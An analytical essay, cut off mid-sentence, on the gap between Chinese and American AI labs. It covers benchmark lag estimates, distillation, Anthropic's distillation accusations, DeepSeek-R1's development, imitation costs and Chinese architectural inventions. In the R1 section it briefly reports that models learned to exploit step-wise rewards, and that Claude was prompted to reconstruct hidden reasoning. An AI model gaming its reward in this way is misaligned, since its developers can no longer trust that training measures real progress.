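| UK AISI, in Clark | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 cybersecurity tests | 4 to 7 |
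| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Interconnects | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Judgement | 3 to 5 |

The best estimate of K3's lag in general ability is probably four or five months. Two estimates for open-weight models are similar. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This compares open-weight models with closed ones rather than China with America, but nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also estimated a four-month gap, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

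K3 therefore shortened the lag considerably but did not close it. Fedasiuk was right that the estimate of six to eight months was out of date for the newest model, but that model has "caught up" only on some tasks.

Another way to measure the lag is to forecast how long Chinese labs will need to match today's best American model. This is much less certain than measuring how long ago American models were as good as K3. By extending the trend of Chinese scores, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview eleven months after its launch, around March 2027. The trends of Moonshot and Zhipu alone pointed to late December 2026. Both forecasts imply a longer lag than K3's own, because the American frontier had just made an unusually large jump.

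### Rankings that Chinese models have led

On some tasks, Chinese models were the frontier. K3 took first place in front-end coding (building the part of a website or app that the user sees) on Arena, a service that shows people the work of two models and asks which they prefer. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that K3 ranked ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 shockwave* (2026), K3 was still first in front-end coding on 22 July, though slightly below the best closed models overall. Its lead therefore lasted at least six days. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, and Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2.

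Arena measures what people like, which is a large part of what matters for a web page. But voters see the page, not its code, so a high ranking doesn't show that the code is easy to maintain.

K3 also shared the lead with Fable 5 on KernelBench, according to scaling01. The benchmark tests whether a model can write kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on AI chips. Better kernels make models cheaper to run and experiments faster, so this skill is especially useful to a lab that is short of chips.

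A month earlier, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which the model works through a programming task by itself. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, for this. Robert Lea, an analyst there, thought K3 showed that Zhipu's success "was not a one-off".

The earliest clear example is ByteDance's video model Seedance 1.0, which topped Artificial Analysis's video rankings in June 2025, ahead of Google's Veo 3, for clips made from both written descriptions and still pictures. Like Arena's, these rankings are based on people choosing between pairs of results without knowing which model made them.

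Seedance matters more to Hassabis's argument than K3 does, because it came out seven months before the podcast. If leading a ranking counted as going beyond the frontier, his claim would already have been false when he made it, and the counterexample would have been a system that outranked one from his own lab. He almost certainly knew this, and he named ByteDance as the most capable Chinese company. He must have meant something more than a better product, which fits his example of a new transformer.

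### Smaller percentages and slower releases

Bloomberg Intelligence expresses the gap as a percentage of performance. ChinaTechNews reports that Bloomberg's figure averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the year before June 2026, then fell to 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. In October the state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of around 3 per cent, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

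One can't convert such percentages into months. On CAISI's competition mathematics test, DeepSeek V4 Pro was only three percentage points behind GPT-5.5, but CAISI put it eight months behind overall. As models get close to full marks, the gap between their scores has to shrink, whether or not the time between them does. The falling percentages do suggest that Chinese models were improving quickly, as do K3's results.

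Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but people familiar with the matter said it could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months, and expected the wait to grow to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad. The reasons were new American limits on that access, in force since 19 November, and better protection against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) adds DeepSeek to the labs with stalled flagships and warns that the gap could widen.

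Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecasts that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months. This figure is not a new measurement of the current lag.

The forecast is plausible because a lag grows when releases stop. On Epoch AI's index, K3 was about level with an American model from early February 2026, which put it five months behind in July. If no Chinese lab had released anything better since, the lag would have passed nine months in November, even if no American lab had sped up. But on 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models three or four times its size. If independent tests confirm this, the delay to GLM-5.5 will matter less.

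Clode's forecast looks wrong about the timing. In January, when he thought China was probably at its peak, its best models were more than eight months behind on Epoch AI's index. Six months later K3 was about five months behind, so China's relative position had improved. The peak may have come in the summer or autumn instead. The reason he gave, American computing power, is close to what is now delaying the Chinese labs. The next flagships from Zhipu and Moonshot should show whether he was early or mistaken.

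## How a lab catches up, and whether copying is easier than inventing

Hassabis says Chinese labs stay so close to the frontier because they are fast followers, quick to build what another developer has shown to be possible. He also considers inventing something "about 100 times harder" than copying it, though a lab can follow without copying.

Suppose a company releases a model that solves hard mathematics problems by writing out long chains of reasoning, and a second lab has a similar model a few months later. The second lab may have copied the first model by training its own on the first model's answers. It may have seen only the results and worked out a method for itself. It may have already been pursuing the same idea independently and finished later. Or it may have improved on the idea, making its model cheaper or more reliable than the original. All of these could look like a lag of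 a few months on a chart of test scores, so telling them apart requires knowing how the second lab built its model.

### What a follower can learn from the leader

The easiest thing for a lab to learn from a competitor is that an approach works. A lab has far more research ideas than it has the compute to test, and most of them will fail. When a competitor succeeds, the lab knows roughly where to focus its effort, even if the competitor explains nothing. A company can hardly hide that its approach works while selling the product.

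Published papers and code reveal much more, and every lab got the transformer this way. The leading American companies now say less about how they train their best models, but researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them, including which approaches failed and were never published. ByteDance gained such experience when it hired Wu Yonghui from Google.

A follower can also learn from the leader's model itself, through distillation.

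### How distillation works

In the simplest form of distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict those answers one token at a time. For a question x and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

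Here p_θ is the probability that the student, with weights θ, assigns to the teacher's next token. The student can learn more from an answer that includes the reasoning than from the result alone, because it can imitate each step.

Averaged over many answers, this quantity is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, so perfect training would produce a copy of the teacher. Real training usually falls short because the student is smaller or the examples don't cover everything the teacher can do.

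DeepSeek measured the effect in *DeepSeek-R1*. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. It separately trained the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning alone, without R1's examples. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Hard science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
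|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The distilled model came fairly close to R1 and did much better than the model that learned by trial and error, even though that model trained for more than 10,000 steps. It's hard to say how much of the remaining gap with R1 is due to distillation, since R1 has about twenty times as many parameters.

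A student can do better than its teacher, however. R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the mathematics problems on an average attempt, but with 64 attempts at each problem, it solved 90 per cent of them at least once. A developer who can check the answers can train the student on only the correct ones, so that it learns from better work than the teacher usually produces. DeepSeek filtered its reasoning examples in this way. The developer can also follow distillation with reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek left out here but expected to help substantially.

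A lab could begin by distilling a competitor's model and still end up with a better one. But it would need a good training method of its own, because a model's answers don't show how its developer trained it.

### From o1 to R1 in four months

When OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning but did not publish the method. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. In DeepSeek's comparison, R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems from the 2024 mathematics competition, and the December version of o1 solved 79.2 per cent. R1 had not just memorised old problems, because it also did well on the 2025 competition, whose problems came out after its training. It solved 75 per cent of them, and o1 solved 80 per cent.

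DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, in about 198 hours on 512 chips. Training R1 itself took about 80 more hours. The two runs together took less than twelve days, which left most of the four months for working out what to do.

Distillation from o1 probably explains little of DeepSeek's speed. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning steps from users, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, so DeepSeek could not have collected them just by asking it questions. The training data for R1's base model ended in July 2024, two months before o1 appeared. R1-Zero improved from solving 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent of the 2024 competition problems without any worked examples to imitate. DeepSeek rewarded it only for correct answers and correct formatting.

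Published research helped DeepSeek but didn't give it a complete method. Early on, DeepSeek tried rewarding the model for each correct step of its reasoning, as other researchers had proposed. It struggled to define a step and judge whether one was correct, and models learned to exploit the reward. It also tried a search method inspired by AlphaGo, the program built by Hassabis's lab, but a text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves. DeepSeek probably wouldn't have tried either approach if it had already had OpenAI's method.

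The approach that worked used an algorithm that DeepSeek's own researchers had published earlier in 2024. DeepSeek may have started its reasoning experiments before o1 came out. It reports that a Qwen model from August 2024 solved 22.3 per cent of the competition problems after training with the same approach, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's own version. But DeepSeek's wording leaves it unclear whether it ran the experiment before o1's release or only used a model from before then.

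DeepSeek most likely learned from o1 that this kind of training worked, and already had most of what it needed. If so, it was a follower that rediscovered the method rather than copying it. The four-month gap is also close to the six months that Hassabis thinks outsiders need to work out and reimplement a leader's idea.

### What DeepSeek owed to Western models

Hassabis was more sceptical, and twice said that DeepSeek had relied on Western models, so its work "wasn't sort of de novo". But in the Paris interview he called its researchers probably the best team he had seen come out of China, according to BGR's *Google AI Chief Says DeepSeek's $6 Million Claim Is 'Exaggerated'*. OpenAI told Bloomberg that Chinese companies "and others" were constantly trying to distil the leading American models, a claim about the industry more than about R1.

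DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed account of R1 by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The company told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. It acknowledged that the base model had learned from the web, which contains text generated by other AI models. In the paper's supplement, DeepSeek says that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have gained knowledge from them indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add such answers in the final phase of pre-training.

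Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the paper and works at the AI company Hugging Face, could not be completely sure that R1 had never trained on OpenAI's examples. But other labs had tried to replicate the method, and their results suggested to him that DeepSeek wouldn't have needed them.

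DeepSeek's denial covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI, whereas Hassabis's accusation covers the outputs of Western models in general. DeepSeek did not publish its training data, so nobody outside the company can check. Hassabis repeated the charge at Davos, four months after the Nature paper, without offering evidence. He may have some, or he may be assuming the charge is true. He is right in the weak sense that R1's base model learned partly from text that Western models had written, but the same is probably true of every large model trained on the recent web, including Google's.

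### Anthropic's charges and the dispute over Kimi K3

The evidence of distillation is stronger for the period after R1. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the labs had used services that resell it.

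MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through technical records of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

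According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude for more than collecting answers. It asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which gets around a developer's decision to hide that reasoning. It also had Claude grade answers to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. A student model trained on such rewards doesn't have to imitate the teacher's answers, and since judging an answer is often easier than producing one, the student could in principle overtake the teacher.

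Training on 800,000 examples was enough to turn an ordinary Qwen model into a strong reasoning model. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges could therefore have made a real difference, though not every exchange becomes a training example. DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges, 150,000, and Anthropic did not say when they took place, so they don't show how much R1 relied on other labs' models.

Anthropic, which has a commercial interest and supports export controls, argued that the rapid progress of these labs depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, so it should not count as evidence that the controls have failed. Anthropic's records may show that the labs used Claude heavily, but not how much worse the Chinese models would have been without it. Distillation is also common and often legitimate, since companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Fortune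 (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins.

Kimi K3 revived the dispute. The day after the model's release, Axios noted that it might reflect American technology. About a week later, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale, according to Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Kratsios also said Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models, according to *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a report from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

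Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot deserved a Guinness World Record if it had researched, distilled, trained and released a frontier model in 15 days. But Fable 5 first came out in June, about five weeks before K3. Five weeks is probably too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, so K3 is probably not just a copy of Fable. Moonshot may have had time to use Fable's answers in post-training, though, since DeepSeek's main training runs for R1 took less than two weeks. It could also have used what it had collected from older Claude models.

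Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other researchers objected that Kratsios had given no evidence, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations. The Chinese government called the American accusations baseless. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, credited K3's success largely to talent, infrastructure and resources, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). She compared distillation to teaching pupils to pass tests, which can produce high scores without the same depth of learning.

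K3's results fit her comparison to some extent. Its best published results were in coding, vision and agent tasks, the same areas Anthropic says Moonshot targeted. It was much weaker in cybersecurity, where a distiller would get less because Anthropic tries to stop Claude from helping with attacks. But customer demand is also concentrated in coding and agents, so Moonshot would have focused on them anyway. Distillation probably helped Moonshot, but the public evidence doesn't show that it was the main reason for K3's success.

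### What the $5.6 million covered

The argument over DeepSeek's costs is partly about whether copying is easier than inventing, because the $5.6 million figure covers only the final training of V3 and leaves out most of the cost of finding out what works. The Nature paper's supplement first gave the cost of turning V3's base version into R1, using the same assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
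|---|---|---|
| Final training of V3 | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Preparing training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

Even the total covers only these runs. It excludes salaries, the purchase of the chips, the failed attempts at rewarding individual steps and at tree search, and the trials on smaller models. DeepSeek first tried its method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but they repeated themselves as their answers grew longer and did not get better at the competition problems.

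Hassabis was therefore right that the famous number was misleading as a total cost. The confusion continued when Scientific American put a cost of $300,000 in its subheading, although according to the article this was on top of about $6 million for the base model.

The final run was still cheap by the standards of the time. But we can't tell from its price whether DeepSeek saved money by following other labs, because a follower saves mostly on the experiments it doesn't have to run.

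### Is inventing 100 times harder than copying?

A simple illustration with invented figures shows how one could arrive at Hassabis's number. Suppose that each research direction costs the same amount, c, to try and has a probability p of succeeding. A lab that tries one direction after another will on average need 1/p attempts, so

$$\text{inventor's cost}=\frac{c}{p},\qquad \text{follower's cost}=c$$

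If one research direction in a hundred succeeds, and each takes the same resources to try, the inventor needs on average a hundred times the resources of a follower who knows which direction worked.

The illustration leaves out the engineering that both labs must do once they have the right idea. Suppose trying a direction costs $1 million and building the finished model another $50 million. An inventor who tries 100 directions then spends $150 million, while a follower who tries only the right one spends $51 million, so inventing costs about three times as much. Hassabis himself says the engineering is already very difficult, which suggests that this shared cost is large.

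It also assumes that every failure takes as many resources as a success. But labs try ideas on small models and drop most of them early, and they can use what they learn from a failed experiment in the next one. The follower also rarely knows exactly which direction worked. DeepSeek knew that OpenAI had succeeded with o1, and roughly how, but still tried at least two approaches that failed. If a follower has to try five directions to find the right one, its advantage in the search falls from a hundredfold to twentyfold.

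Economists have measured the cost of imitation in other industries. Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, studied 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product cost about 65 per cent as much as developing the original and took about 70 per cent as long. Costs varied widely between products, and in about half of the cases imitation cost either less than 40 per cent or more than 90 per cent as much as the original.

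By that average, inventing costs about one and a half times as much as imitating. But these costs of bringing a product to market include factories and the start of manufacturing, which an imitator also has to pay for. The products had also all succeeded, so the comparison probably misses much of what companies spend on ideas that fail. And an AI lab can train its model on a competing model's answers to millions of questions, while a machinery company can't use a competitor's product that way. The ratio for language models could be much higher than 1.5, but nobody seems to have measured it.

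A factor of 100 is therefore plausible for the search for a new idea but much too high for the whole cost of a frontier model. Hassabis was talking about scientific invention, so he may have meant only the search. But if he is right that inventing is so much more expensive than copying, a lab with little compute has a good reason to copy, whatever its mindset.

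## What counts as innovating beyond the frontier

Hassabis's claim that Chinese labs had not innovated beyond the frontier could mean at least four things. It could mean that they had not given the field a new foundation, as Google did with the transformer, or that they had not found any technique the leading labs lacked. It could also mean that no Chinese model had been the first to do something, or that no Chinese lab had made a known ability much cheaper. Hardly anyone anywhere has produced a new foundation since 2017, but a Chinese company had found an important new technique by 2021.

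### How high Hassabis sets the bar

On the podcast Hassabis asked for something like "a new transformer", but he has also used a lower standard. On 9 February 2025, he said of DeepSeek's work that "there's no actual new scientific advance there" and that it used "known techniques", according to BANG Premier's *Google’s DeepMind CEO sees ‘no actual new scientific advance’* (2025). A single useful new technique would answer that complaint, even if it didn't change the whole field.

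In an interview published by CMSWire, Hassabis described two kinds of research at Google. One is scaling up current ideas, which he said "also involves innovation". The other is "blue sky" work on new architectures, and he gave the transformer as an example. When he says that Chinese labs haven't innovated beyond the frontier, he doesn't say which kind of innovation he means.

Hassabis probably doesn't require a literal replacement for the transformer. In his April interview, which Versolexis transcribes, he expected future systems to build on today's large models rather than replace them. He also said that today's models can't learn much after training, have crude memory, plan badly over long periods, and fail at elementary things when a question is reworded. A Chinese lab that was the first to solve the problem of learning after training would presumably satisfy him, even if its model was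 still a transformer.

### What the transformer borrowed

Whether work uses "known techniques" is a poor test of innovation, because the transformer might fail it. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to recurrent translation systems in 2014. Three years later, Google's researchers showed that a translation system could use attention without recurrence. That was a major discovery, but an unfriendly reviewer could have called it a new arrangement of old components.

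One of those components came from Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, where four researchers were trying in 2015 to train networks with many more layers than usual. Beyond a certain depth, extra layers made networks worse even on the examples used for training, when they should have helped. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports an error rate of 27.9 per cent for an ordinary network with 18 layers and 28.5 per cent for one with 34.

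Their solution was the residual connection, a shortcut that carries a layer's input around the layer and adds it to the output:

$$y=F(x)+x$$

Here x is the input and F(x) is what the layer computes. The layer only has to learn a correction to its input, and it can learn to output zero if no correction is needed. With these shortcuts, the error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.0 per cent. The team then trained networks with 152 layers and won the main image-recognition competition of 2015. The 2017 transformer has a residual connection around every attention step, and today's language models still use residual connections.

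Residual connections also had predecessors. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition," the paper that introduced them, cites much older work on shortcut connections, and another group published a similar design, highway networks, at about the same time. Almost every invention has predecessors, so having them shouldn't disqualify one as an innovation.

### Rotary position embedding

A clearer Chinese case is rotary position embedding, which Jianlin Su and five colleagues at the Shenzhen company Zhuiyi Technology described in 2021. It encodes word order, which attention by itself doesn't account for. A transformer needs this information to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The original transformer added a pattern of numbers to each word to mark its position.

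Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, rotate the queries and keys instead. Suppose that a query and a key each consist of two numbers, so that one can draw them as arrows on a sheet of paper. The method turns the query of the word at position m by an angle of mθ, and the key of the word at position n by nθ. The attention score, before scaling, is then

$$q_m\cdot k_n=|q|\,|k|\cos\big(\varphi+(m-n)\theta\big)$$

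where φ is the angle between the arrows before the rotation. The positions appear only as the difference m − n, so the score depends on how far apart the words are and not on where they stand in the text. Real queries and keys are much longer. The method splits them into pairs of numbers and turns each pair at a different speed.

Su first published the idea in Chinese blog posts. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, then tested it and explained it in English for a wider audience. Models with 1.4 billion parameters converged about 30 per cent faster with Su's method than with the position method used in OpenAI's GPT-3, and 10 to 20 per cent faster than with one from Google's T5. The rotations added only 1 to 3 per cent to the running time.

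Google itself adopted rotary embedding in its PaLM model (interdb.jp, *Positional Encoding*), so it probably had nothing better at the time. In *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026) call rotary embedding "a core component of modern Transformer architectures".

So if Hassabis meant that no Chinese company had ever found a technique the leading labs lacked, his claim was already false when he made it. He can reply that he was talking about the companies that now compete with Google, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and that Zhuiyi was never one of them. That is a fair reading of the interview, but it narrows his claim from China as a whole to a handful of companies over about three years.

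Rotary embedding is also a much smaller advance than the transformer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed components from a small transformer and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same performance. Changing the position method made only a small difference. A technique can become standard because it is simple and slightly better than the alternatives.

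### Whose invention counts as Chinese

Chinese researchers developed residual connections at Microsoft's laboratory in China. The work could count as American because Microsoft paid for it, or as Chinese because of who did it and where. Kaiming He, the first author, later moved to the United States, where he worked for Facebook and then MIT. His inventions there would count as American by employer and location, and as Chinese only by his origins.

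Google DeepMind raises the same difficulty. It has its headquarters in London, a British founder and an American owner. Hassabis avoids the problem by speaking of "the West", but anyone who restates his claim as one about America and China has to decide whether to count AlphaGo as an American innovation.

DeepSeek is much easier to classify as Chinese, because the company, its location and most of its people are Chinese. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, recruited mainly from leading Chinese universities and said in 2023 that recent graduates held most of the core technical posts, according to UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*. ByteDance is also a Chinese company, but it hired Wu Yonghui from Google.

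Hassabis blames the mindset of the Chinese labs, so the best way to test his argument is to credit each invention to the organisation that chose and funded the work. By that rule, residual connections, which Microsoft's Beijing lab developed, count as Microsoft's work and don't refute him. But they make it hard to argue that researchers in Beijing lack the ability to invent. If mindset is the obstacle, it must lie in what Chinese companies ask such researchers to work on.

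This rule also has a weakness because inventors leave. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that 13 of the 29 named authors on the AlphaFold 2 paper have left DeepMind. Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, has also left. Google keeps the credit for what they did there, but its record is now a weaker guide to who will make the next breakthrough.

### Western labs by the same standard

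The most serious objection to the "new transformer" test is that Western labs also fail it. No design has replaced the transformer since 2017. Hassabis himself thinks artificial general intelligence may need one or two more breakthroughs of that size, and the labs he considers inventive haven't made them either.

Gundlach and colleagues give some idea of how unusual the transformer was. They estimate that better algorithms made training about 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, measured at the scale of 2023 models. That number is the product of three others:

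| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From recurrent networks to the transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| The other changes they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The estimates are rough because they extrapolate to much larger models from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters. They also leave out improvements in training data and everything after 2023. But the transformer's lead is so large that moderate errors wouldn't erase it.

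If such inventions are this rare, it means little that Chinese labs hadn't made one. Suppose that they occur at random about once every nine years worldwide, and that Chinese labs are good enough to make a third of them. The chance that China produces none in three years is

$$e^{-\frac{3}{9}\times\frac{1}{3}}\approx 0.9$$

The inputs are guesses, but the result isn't sensitive to them. Even if Chinese labs were producing their full share of major innovations, they would most likely not have produced one comparable to the transformer by January 2026.

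It can also take years to recognise a new foundation. In the small models that Gundlach and colleagues trained, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as a recurrent network at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. They extrapolated that the advantage was about 77 times at the scale used in 2017 and kept growing. Someone who tested the transformer only on small models would have underrated it, and people could underrate a design that a Chinese lab published in 2025 for the same reason.

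Hassabis's defenders can answer that Western labs have produced innovations since 2017 that are smaller than the transformer but much bigger than rotary embedding. Reasoning models are the best example in language, and OpenAI had them before DeepSeek did, as Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* describes. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although the models cost more to run. On a logarithmic scale, as before, a tenfold gain is roughly half the transformer's 77-fold gain in 2017.

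AlphaFold, the other candidate, gave biologists an ability they had wanted for decades. More than two million researchers in 190 countries have used its second version, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. But AlphaFold changed structural biology far more than it changed AI, and it itself relies heavily on attention.

This answer is partly convincing. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each produced something since 2017 that other developers had to follow, and it is reasonable to ask whether any Chinese lab had done as much by January 2026. But this answer replaces the "new transformer" test with a lower standard, which must then apply to the Chinese labs too. Most Western developers would also fail to meet that lower standard.

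Hassabis's figures for Google's record make the standard even less clear. In April he credited Google with about 90 per cent of the breakthroughs behind modern AI, and the examples he gave all date from 2017 or earlier. Two months before, in an interview reported by Fortune (2026), he had said that something like 90 per cent of the industry builds on Google's discoveries. The earlier claim is much easier to defend, because the transformer alone could make it true. By the same reasoning, nearly all of the industry builds on residual connections, which were developed in Beijing.

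### Firsts and lower costs

Being first to reach a capability is easier to check than having a new idea, but it is a worse measure of invention because a lab can get there first by training a bigger model with a known method. If Chinese labs are months behind on general ability, they were not the first to reach it, so by this measure the claim about innovation mostly repeats the claim about the lag. It adds something only for narrower abilities, such as video generation, where ByteDance's Seedance led a ranking in June 2025.

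Lower cost may seem the least impressive of the four achievements, and Hassabis treated it that way in Paris. A commenter on Slashdot's *DeepMind Chief Dismisses DeepSeek's AI Breakthrough as 'Known Techniques'* (2025) agreed that DeepSeek had made no scientific breakthrough, but thought it had shown that the state of the art was neither very expensive nor very complicated. Another doubted that the distinction between science and engineering mattered, since DeepSeek's changes were new and useful either way.

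There is a case for counting efficiency gains as innovation beyond the frontier, because they can also lead to more capable models. If a new method matches an old one with a tenth of the compute, a poor lab can use it to build the same model for less money, and a rich lab can use it to train as though it had ten times as many chips. A method developed in Hangzhou to save money could therefore help a lab in California advance the frontier.

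However, a lower cost counts only if the reduction exceeds the general trend. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms increase efficiency about 2.1 times a year, and they discuss an earlier estimate of 2.8. At those rates, a lab that matches a model six months later should need 30 to 40 per cent less compute because the whole field has improved. Hassabis was referring to this trend when he mentioned the efficiency curve in Paris.

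### What the leading labs keep private

Outsiders can often find out whether a technique is new to the published literature, but usually not whether Google or OpenAI was already using it.

This has become a bigger problem as the labs have grown more secretive. Nolan cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing, but one of its researchers, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now".

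Hassabis had told an interviewer two months earlier that Google had published "almost all of our innovations", according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). That may have been true of the past, but by January 2026, according to Albergotti's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (2026), he was saying that commercial pressure kept labs from sharing some of their work as openly as before. He called this "a shame" but understandable.

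His remark about DeepSeek's "known techniques" is hard to assess for this reason. If he meant techniques known from published papers, anyone can check DeepSeek's reports against them, but if he meant techniques known inside Google, outsiders have to take his word for it. He said that Google and DeepMind had invented "many" of them, not necessarily all. The stronger claim, that DeepSeek used nothing Google didn't already have, would depend on private knowledge.

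Secrecy also distorts the comparison in China's favour. DeepSeek and several other Chinese labs publish their methods, so a count of published inventions includes everything they find but only what Google releases. Some inventions that appear to have come first from Chinese labs may have been made earlier by another lab that kept them secret.

Discovering something second can still be good evidence of inventiveness. If DeepSeek independently worked out something that Google had kept secret, it didn't go beyond the frontier, but it did the same intellectual work as Google. Such a case would support Hassabis's claim that Chinese labs hadn't shown they could innovate beyond the frontier, but it would undermine his explanation that they have the wrong mindset.

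The best evidence of innovation beyond the frontier is adoption by a frontier lab, as when Google used rotary embedding in PaLM. Google also publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models, so outsiders can compare their design with Chinese ones, though Gemini may use different methods. Raschka's *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* discusses changes in Gemma 4 alongside those in DeepSeek V4. Researchers also carry knowledge with them when they change labs. People at leading labs told Albergotti that this happens so often that the research might as well be published, but it helps competitors more than the public.

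### The four meanings

Each meaning calls for different evidence against Hassabis's claim, in every case from work that existed by January 2026.

- (a) A new foundation for the field, as the transformer was. The claim would fail if most leading labs came to build on a Chinese design, or if a Chinese lab had been first to solve a basic problem such as learning after training.
- (b) A new technique that the leading labs did not have. Adoption by those labs after a Chinese lab published it would be the strongest evidence. Independent tests showing a clear gain over their known methods would be weaker, because of secrecy.
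- (c) Being first to a capability. Independent tests would have to show a Chinese model doing something that no earlier model could do.
- (d) Reaching a known capability at much lower cost. A Chinese lab would need full and checkable costs that were well below the general trend for that date.

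## Chinese changes to model design cited against the claim

By the time Hassabis spoke to CNBC, Chinese labs had published a series of new components for large language models. Most came from DeepSeek, and most reduce the computing resources needed to process long texts. Several are good candidates for meaning (b) in the list above, a technique the leading labs lacked, or (d), a known ability at much lower cost, but none is (a), a new foundation for the field.

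### Latent attention

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention with its V2 model in May 2024. It shrinks the key-value cache, which holds a separate set of keys and values for every layer and every head (a head is one of the attention calculations that run in parallel). According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, V3 has 61 layers of 128 heads, and each key and each value consists of 128 numbers. With ordinary attention it would have to store

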